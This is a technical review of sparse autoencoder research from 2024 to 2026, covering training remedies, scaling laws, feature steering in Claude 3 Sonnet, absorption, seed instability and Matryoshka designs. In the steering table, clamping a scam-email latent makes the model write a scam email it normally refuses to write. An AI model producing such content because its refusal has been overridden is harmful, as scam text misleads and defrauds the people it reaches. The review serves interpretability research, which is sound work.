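At the start of 2024, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on the models in everyday use. The dictionaries of 2023 had at most 131,072 latents and were trained on activations from small models. A larger model presumably represents many more features, so it should need a larger dictionary. But as dictionaries grew, more and more of their latents stopped activating.

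### Dead latents and their remedies

A latent's pre-activation is the number the encoder computes for it before applying ReLU. ReLU is flat below zero, so an input that makes the pre-activation negative gives the latent no gradient. If training pushes the pre-activation below zero on every input, the latent stops getting any gradient and is dead. Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it has not fired on any of the last 10 million tokens. Dead latents take up memory and computation but contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

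In 2023, Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. Several times during training, they gave these latents new weights that pointed towards activations the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Anthropic next tried "ghost grads", an extra loss that gave dead latents a gradient.

By April 2024, Anthropic had stopped using both. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a new training recipe that left fewer than 1% of latents dead. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent starts out detecting the same direction that it writes. The L1 coefficient starts at zero and rises over the first 5% of training. Dictionary directions can have any length, and the penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its direction, so shrinking the value and lengthening the direction to compensate doesn't lower the penalty. The researchers thought this last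 change mattered most for lowering the loss. They hadn't tested every change separately, so it is unclear which ones kept latents alive.

The recipe worked less well in larger dictionaries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest.

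A month later, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more durable remedy in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They also started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added an auxiliary loss. If e = x − x̂ is the error left by the main reconstruction, the auxiliary loss is

‖e − ê‖²

where ê is an attempt to rebuild e from dead latents alone, usually the 512 with the largest pre-activations. Dead latents therefore learn to represent what the live ones miss. The researchers multiplied this loss by about 1/32 before adding it to the main one, and it increased the cost of training by about 10%.

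| Language model | Latents | Remedy | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 million | None | Up to 90% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | April 2024 recipe | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | April 2024 recipe | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | April 2024 recipe | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | Transposed start and auxiliary loss | 7% |

The rows differ in more than the remedy, so they don't measure its effect precisely. Still, about 15 million of OpenAI's 16 million latents were live, compared with about 12 million of Anthropic's 34 million.

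### How TopK works

Gao and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty, reviving the k-sparse autoencoder of 2013. With U as the encoder, D as the dictionary and c as a constant vector, their autoencoder computes

z = TopK(U(x − c))

x̂ = Dz + c

As in 2013, TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Training also minimises the squared error, as it did then, but adds the auxiliary loss.

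For example, take four latents in three dimensions, with directions

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (−0.6, 0, −0.8).

Let the rows of U be the same directions, c be zero and k be 2. The activation x = (2, 1.5, 1) has pre-activations 2, 1.5, 1 and −2. TopK keeps the two largest, so z = (2, 1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (2, 1.5, 0), with a squared error of 1. No L1 penalty shrinks the two values.

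Any threshold between 1 and 1.5 would have selected the same two latents. TopK is therefore equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold adjusts to each input so that exactly k latents are active.

Fixing L0 in advance also makes autoencoders easier to compare, because under an L1 penalty, L0 can differ a lot between autoencoders with nearly the same loss. Anthropic describes cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

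On GPT-2 small, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU autoencoders at the same sparsity, and about as accurately as gated ones. Their advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK's advantage must come partly from choosing better latents or learning better directions. This agrees with what Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found for gated autoencoders.

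### Letting the number of latents vary

A fixed k sets the same limit on active latents for every token, however complicated the token is. In the example above, the activation needed three latents, but TopK kept only two. A second activation, (3, 0.1, 0), has pre-activations 3, 0.1, 0 and −1.8, so TopK keeps a second latent whose value of 0.1 hardly matters.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably wasteful and that it would be better to limit the average number of active latents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by pooling the pre-activations of all n inputs in a training batch and keeping the n × k largest. With the two activations above as the batch, both methods keep four values:

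| Activation | Kept by TopK | Squared error | Kept by BatchTopK | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5, 1) | 2 and 1.5 | 1 | 2, 1.5 and 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0.1, 0) | 3 and 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0.01 |

Under this rule, the latents that are active for one token depend on the other tokens in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, the autoencoder switches to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. This makes it a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all its latents.

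(An ordinary TopK autoencoder doesn't convert as well. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold was less accurate than TopK if it let more than the training number of latents through. Adding a second reconstruction loss with 4k latents solved this, but made the autoencoder slightly worse at k.)

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with k between 16 and 64. With BatchTopK, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The tokens that used the fewest were mostly start-of-text markers, which carry little information. At the same average L0, BatchTopK generally had lower reconstruction error than TopK and did less damage to the language model's predictions.

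The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. BatchTopK was better on both measures for GPT-2 small. For Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations more accurately at every sparsity, but damaged predictions less than JumpReLU only at k = 16. The BatchTopK researchers argue that its advantage over JumpReLU is direct control of L0, though Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already given JumpReLU much the same control with a squared penalty on L0. The BatchTopK researchers didn't test whether people could interpret its latents, and only argued that they should resemble TopK latents.

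BatchTopK has stayed in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for all its autoencoders and applies a threshold after training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) combines it with the old remedy for dead latents, resampling up to 2% of them at a time.

### Scaling laws

Training a dictionary with millions of latents takes a lot of computation, so researchers wanted to predict the result from smaller runs. The computation is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount, using more latents means training for fewer steps. In April 2024, Anthropic studied how best to balance the two on a four-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best balance, the loss fell roughly as a power of the computation used. The best number of latents and the best number of steps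 also grew as powers of the computation, the number of latents somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues used these trends to decide how long to train the largest dictionary.

Gao and colleagues doubted that autoencoders should be compared at a fixed amount of computation. Unlike a language model, which is used for its predictions, an autoencoder is used for its latents, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error without having better latents. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped falling. For GPT-4 activations, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Each token also took more computation with a larger dictionary, so doubling the number of latents roughly tripled the total computation.

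The final error depended on both n and k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 corresponds to always guessing the average activation. The formula gives these values:

| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The bottom row comes from the second exponential, which doesn't depend on n. The third row is an extrapolation, because OpenAI didn't have enough computing power to train the largest autoencoder to convergence. The formula applies only when k is far below the number of dimensions.

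The researchers hadn't expected a limit on how far adding latents could reduce the error, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any activation perfectly. Yet the curves fitted much better with a constant error that no number of latents removes. The researchers suspect that part of each activation has little or no structure. When they trained on random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell only as n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents, compared with roughly n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small. Error that shrinks so slowly would look constant over any practical range of sizes. This explanation is plausible but untested, and superposition theory, which treats the activation as a sum of sparse features, did not predict the constant error.

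For a given k, larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar slow decline for vectors that represent whole scientific abstracts. At k = 16, the error fell as n^−0.12 for astronomy papers and n^−0.13 for computer science papers, though those fits have no term for a minimum error.

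### Measuring more than reconstruction

OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but like the percentages for Gemma-7B, this figure makes the reconstructions look better than they are, because the baseline is a residual stream set to zero. Gao and colleagues proposed measuring how much computation it would take to train a language model to the same loss. GPT-4 with the reconstructions had the same loss as a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computation.

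They also tested the latents themselves, mostly on GPT-2 small:

- **Known properties.** For 61 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as its sentiment or language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer.
- **Simple explanations.** A program described each latent by short patterns of tokens, and the researchers checked both how many of the latent's activations the patterns caught and how often the patterns were wrong, which the scores used in 2023 had tended to miss.
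- **Narrow effects.** They removed one latent at a time and measured how widely the change spread over the model's predictions for that token and the ones that followed. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the predictions, compared with 60% for a coordinate of the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all these measures. No single k was best, even with a fixed dictionary size, because raising k made the token patterns less accurate but improved the other two measures until k approached the number of dimensions. At k = 512, in a 768-dimensional stream, many latents fired very often and were noticeably harder to interpret.

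The token patterns can describe only simple latents, and the 61 questions reflect the researchers' guesses about which features a model should have. The researchers also looked at randomly chosen activations and concluded that a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues kept the ReLU encoder and L1 penalty. They trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

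Many latents responded to much more abstract properties than the latents found in 2023 had. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another fired on various mistakes in code, such as division by zero and the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose.

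To test what the latents do, the researchers fixed one at an extreme value while the model ran:

| Latent | Value, relative to its highest observed value | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | Describes itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 times | Invents an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times | Gives the output that code with a bug would have had without it |
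| Addition | 5 times | Treats a function that multiplies as one that adds |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Writes a scam email it would normally refuse to write |

The effects match the labels, which the researchers had chosen by looking only at the inputs that activate each latent. This is strong evidence that the directions are meaningful within the model. But values this large never occur in normal use, so the demonstrations reveal less about how the model uses the latents on ordinary text.

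Removing latents on an ordinary prompt is a better test of that. Given "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the model should prefer "sad" to "happy". Of the two latents whose removal most affected this preference, one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness. Some of the most active latents mattered less, including one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". The example is encouraging, but the researchers describe it as a proof of concept.

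"Scaling Monosemanticity" also compared random latents with random neurons. This time Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote and tested the descriptions, and the latents had significantly higher automated interpretability scores. In the smallest dictionary, 82% of the latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most weren't copies of neurons.

Templeton and colleagues had no way to measure interpretability, so they used the training loss as a proxy. An alternative to the L1 penalty had improved their numerical measures but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they couldn't explain. They believed shrinkage was still significantly harming the autoencoders. They also suspected that the model spreads some features over several layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer can't fully capture. Finding every feature in every layer with current methods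 would probably take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

### Open collections

Few outsiders could check these results, because Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are proprietary. OpenAI released its autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing the GPT-4 latents. Google DeepMind made the largest open release of 2024 in August. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provided more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters and selected layers of the 27-billion version. Academic groups could seldom afford to train such a collection.

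Gemma Scope's successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters for the release. The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) lists dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at three places in every layer. At four layers of each model, the residual-stream dictionaries have up to a million latents. The team trained the dictionaries with JumpReLU activations, a penalty meant to keep L0 near a chosen value, and an extra penalty on latents that fire very often, because such latents had been a weakness of the 2024 design.

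The collection also includes transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its latents describe the layer's computation and not just its activations. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for several layers, which is meant to capture features that are spread across them. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, they had to filter out many latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept.

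### Why dictionary width is not a count of features

Researchers choose the number of latents mainly according to the available computing power, and nearly two thirds of the 34 million latents were dead, so 34 million is not a count of features.

The number of live latents isn't a count of features either. Sharkey and colleagues' work on synthetic data had suggested that dead latents might reveal the true number of features. But on GPT-2 small, an autoencoder with 2 million latents could end up with most of them dead or most of them alive, depending on how training started and whether it included the auxiliary loss. The share of dead latents therefore reflects the training method more than the model.

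Feature splitting continued in these larger dictionaries. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. All eleven might correspond to distinctions the model makes, or the largest dictionary might have split the feature only because it had spare latents. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can score well on the usual tests while splitting one of the network's features into several latents. Gao and colleagues also found pairs of frequently active latents with nearly opposite directions, in which one latent seemed only to cancel errors in the other.

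In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate direction for every possible activation would reconstruct perfectly with k = 1 but reveal nothing about the model's features.

A dictionary can also have too few latents. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared more than about once in N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, N was about 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

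The model may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features in the layer they studied, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

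## Where learned latents depart from the theory, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 onwards, researchers tested several expectations based on superposition theory, and none fully held. If a network stores its features as sparse, overlapping directions, a good sparse autoencoder should find them. Each latent should then fire whenever its feature is present, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same dictionary, and a larger dictionary should add missing features without changing the ones already found.

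### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several narrower ones, can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a Gemma Scope autoencoder with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". A researcher can combine the two to detect the letter in either case.

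"A is for Absorption" (2024) also identified a less visible problem, called absorption. A general latent seems to represent a feature but fails to fire on certain inputs because a more specific latent fires instead.

To study this, they used the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on these activations and looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No autoencoder's latents identified first letters as accurately as the probes did.

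Latent 6510 in layer 3 had an F1 score of 0.81 as a detector of words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short", which the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it added about as much along the probe's direction.

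Removing latent 1085, the latent for "short", harmed the model's spelling of that word far more than removing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first deleted the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe. The information that "short" starts with S had therefore moved into this latent.

Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption if the probe was right, the letter's main latents were all off, and one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. It occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves with L1 penalties or TopK. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the letter together or a main latent still fires weakly.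 The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another token.

### Why a sparsity objective rewards absorption

Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular unit vectors s and t. If we ignore all other features, the word "short" has the activation s + t, and other words starting with S have the activation s.

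A faithful autoencoder has one latent for each direction, and both fire on "short". An absorbing autoencoder changes the general latent's encoder direction to s − t and the specific latent's dictionary direction to s + t. On "short", the general latent computes

(s − t)·(s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0

and stays off, while the specific latent supplies both directions. Both autoencoders reconstruct every word exactly. Here is the count for 100 words that start with S, ten of which are "short":

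| | Faithful | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents, 90 other words | 90 | 90 |
| Active latents, 10 cases of "short" | 20 | 10 |
| Total active latents | 110 | 100 |
| Sum of latent values | 110 | 104.1 |

The last figure is above 100 because s + t has length 1.41. If every dictionary direction must have length 1, the specific latent needs a value of 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length, which makes the reduction in the L1 penalty larger. Either way, absorption lowers both an L0 and an L1 penalty, and in a TopK autoencoder it frees a place for another latent.

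The features in this example are sparse, linear and even perpendicular, so they satisfy all the theory's assumptions. The training objective therefore causes absorption, which would occur even if superposition theory were entirely right about the network.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, the second feature's latent stopped firing whenever the first feature was present.

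Absorption could also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent could fire at 0.22 where the true value was 1. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 if both were present. These gaps are hard to notice because people usually label a latent by reading the passages that activate it, and absorption affects passages that don't activate it. The gaps would matter most to someone using a latent to find every case of a behaviour, such as deception.

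### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the dictionary depends on the random initialization. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

They then paired the latents of the two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of latents were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. When two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each were trained on Llama 3 8B from different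 seeds, 30% of the latents were shared.

Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it was active. The latent paired with it under the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10 and a description that predicted poorly. But on average, latents found under more seeds had better descriptions.

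Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs. This counts against the idea that runs disagree because the network has far more features than one dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection of real ones. If that were the reason, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would contain a larger share of the total. Longer training did increase the overlap, so some of the disagreement may come from stopping too early.

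Agreement between seeds also depends on the autoencoder's design. On GPT-2, ordinary and gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more between seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents recurred in smaller ReLU dictionaries. TopK autoencoders, which reconstruct more accurately, therefore seem to learn less stable dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss. The classical uniqueness results don't rule this out, because they apply to the best dictionary, which training may not reach.

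### Latents made of other latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents could be the basic units of a network's computation. They required such units to be unique, complete and indivisible.

Researchers tested whether a smaller autoencoder's dictionary was complete by adding latents from a larger autoencoder, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the new latent duplicates something the smaller dictionary already represents, and should replace an old latent instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so they mostly sorted latents by their similarity to those in the smaller dictionary, after checking that similarity predicted a latent's effect on the reconstruction error.

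Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller autoencoder with 768 latents. One of those 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's squared error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent was active than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger autoencoder. The smaller autoencoder was therefore missing information, and its latents were not just broader versions of those in the larger one.

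Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". With nine latents, an autoencoder can give each combination its own latent and activate only one per input. A sparsity objective favours the nine-latent dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

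Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

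The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from that autoencoder, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstructions only slightly worse. So large dictionaries seem to contain many latents that combine what smaller dictionaries represent separately.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the named parts do not fully account for a latent. Being able to divide a direction also doesn't prove that the network treats the parts separately, since a model might well use "Einstein" as a unit when it recalls facts about him. The results do show that dictionary size determines which parts the autoencoder combines into one latent and which it separates. The researchers recommend choosing the size to suit the task, though they have no rule for doing so.

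### The remaining error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the autoencoders' reconstruction error, all of which they call "dark matter". OpenAI's scaling laws had suggested that part of this error would remain however many latents one added.

They took the error e = x − x̂ and found the matrix B that best predicts it from the activation. This divides the error into two parts:

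e = Bx + (e − Bx)

The linear part, Bx, can include features missing from the dictionary. If a missing feature has direction w and a dot product with x gives its strength, then its contribution is a linear function of x. The nonlinear part is what remains after subtracting Bx.

B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error of public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the autoencoder. It wasn't just correcting for shrinkage, because the predicted error pointed in a rather different direction from the activation. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

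In the middle layers of the Gemma models, adding latents at a fixed L0 reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part about the same. If this trend continues, wider dictionaries will never remove the nonlinear part from these layers. In other layers, it fell somewhat.

The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer unlearned features than the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts still increased the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

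A better encoder, which chose the latents iteratively, reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%, and almost none of the reduction came from the nonlinear part. Reconstructions from earlier components of the model predicted 4 to 14% of it. Since the nonlinear part depends on x̂ as well as x, the autoencoder may have created some of it, so its existence doesn't prove that the network has nonlinear features.

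### Features that are not single directions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gives more direct evidence against describing every feature with a single direction. It defines features that need two or more dimensions and can't be reduced to simpler ones, and uses sparse autoencoders to find groups of latents that belong to such features. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each formed a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles to compute which day or month comes a given number of steps after another.

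A dictionary can still reconstruct a circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week, from three directions 120 degrees apart, with at most two active at once. A point halfway between two of these directions needs both latents at a value of 1, for a sum of 2, while a latent pointing straight at it would need only a value of 1. A sparsity objective therefore favors a separate latent for each day. The result would look like ordinary feature splitting, and no latent would represent the order of the days.

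*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares two ways of capturing such a curved set of points. The first treats concepts as directions, as ordinary sparse autoencoders do, and uses a fixed group of directions whose span contains the curve. The second treats concepts as points and places landmarks along the curve, so that their arrangement preserves its shape.

Researchers don't yet agree that the weekday circle is continuous. Some activations for weekday names lie on the arcs between days, which could mean that the model represents positions between, say, Monday and Tuesday, or that the surrounding text has shifted the whole pattern. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests this with 32,799 excerpts of ordinary text ending in a weekday, replacing only the final word with each of the seven days. If all seven activations shift together, a point on an arc needn't represent a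 time between two days. Each day could instead be a spoke, as the title puts it, and seven separate latents would then be a better description than the circle suggests.

### Training on the model's output

Since squared error takes no account of what later layers use, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced it with a measure of the effect on the model's predictions. They insert the reconstruction into the language model, run the remaining layers, and minimise

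KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ zᵢ

Here y is the model's normal prediction, ŷ is its prediction with the reconstruction, and φ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The language model's weights stay fixed, unlike in the earlier work on codebook features.

Such an autoencoder might produce the right prediction by making later layers do something they wouldn't normally do. To discourage this, a second version also penalises the squared difference between the normal and altered activations in all later layers. These are the results for three autoencoders trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

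| Trained to match | L0 | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The prediction | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The prediction and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Ordinary autoencoders thus needed about twice as many active latents, or more, to preserve the model's performance equally well. This suggests many of their latents describe patterns that matter little for prediction. In one case, the ordinary autoencoder faithfully represented a direction of low importance that the second end-to-end version left out. The end-to-end dictionaries also contained fewer clusters of similar directions, a sign of less splitting.

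The comparison favors end-to-end training in one respect, because autoencoders are scored on nearly the same quantity that end-to-end training minimizes. Braun and colleagues respond that the method is meant to explain the model's performance, so training should optimize for that. They also found no loss of interpretability, even though the training doesn't reward it.

In the version trained only on predictions, activations in later layers were much further from normal, and the latents weren't robust across random seeds. The second version largely corrected the later-layer activations. Both took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary autoencoder. Neither changes the sparsity penalty, so the incentive for absorption remains.

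### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, dealt with absorption directly. They named their design after Russian nesting dolls, because it contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation alone, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

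loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + auxiliary loss

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same value in every dictionary that includes it.

The word "short" shows why this helps. Suppose there are two nested dictionaries, and the smaller one includes the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". The activation is again s + t:

| "Starts with S" latent | Error, smaller dictionary | Error, larger dictionary | Total |
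|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off, because of absorption | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Absorption still means one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss, because the smaller dictionary lacks the specific latent and can't reconstruct the input accurately unless the general one fires. This penalty applies only if some dictionary includes the general latent without the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, training still favors absorption.

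On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, a Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, versus 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder typically used three latents to represent a first letter, while the Matryoshka autoencoder needed only one. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder's latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once that name had its own latent. In a Matryoshka autoencoder with both latents, the one for female words still fired on "Lily".

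The Matryoshka autoencoder's drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, its effect on the language model's loss was similar to that of other designs. Bussmann and colleagues therefore argue that absorption results from short-sighted training objectives and is not a basic limit of sparse autoencoders. The result supports their claim about absorption but doesn't settle the other problems. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents recur across training runs or levels of sparsity. The researcher must also choose the nested sizes, because nothing in the network determines them.

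### What each encoder assumes

Most of the theory on these problems came after the experiments. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues study how the choice of encoder, such as TopK or JumpReLU, limits the concepts an autoencoder can extract.

The encoder equations give some idea of these limits. A ReLU latent is active when u·x + b is positive, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. If it fires at positions 1 and 3 along a line, it must also fire at position 2, so it can't represent a property that is present at both ends of a range but absent in the middle. In a TopK encoder, doubling x − c doubles all the pre-activations and leaves the selection the same, so TopK can't use different latents for two concepts that differ only in distance from c.

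Researchers can use this kind of analysis to identify, before training a given encoder, data on which it must fail. A concept missing from one kind of autoencoder may therefore still be present in the network. The analysis doesn't show whether a language model's features have such shapes.

### Splitting and absorption as optimal solutions

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives a condition that the latents of any optimal dictionary must meet under squared error and an L1 penalty. He leaves out the encoder and makes no assumptions about how the data arose.

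For two latents, each of which is sometimes off, the condition is fairly simple. Let c be the cosine similarity of their directions and μ the average value of latent 1. While latent 2 is off, the quantity

(z₁ − μ) / μ

must cover a range that includes −c. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

Suppose latent 1 equals 1 on 10% of inputs and is off otherwise, so μ is 0.1. The quantity is −1 when latent 1 is off and 9 when it is on. If the two latents are independent, both values occur while latent 2 is off. The range from −1 to 9 includes every possible −c, so the condition holds.

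Let latent 1 stand for "short" and latent 2 for "starts with S", and suppose both fire faithfully. Latent 1 is off whenever latent 2 is off, so the quantity is always −1. The condition then requires c to be 1, so the two directions must be identical. A dictionary with distinct, faithful latents for both features therefore can't be optimal. Absorption satisfies the condition because it turns the general latent off when the specific one is on.

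Training such an autoencoder for longer can't restore the general latent, because the objective itself prevents it. Feature splitting is also not evidence that a network lacks general concepts, because the method would split them even if the network had them.

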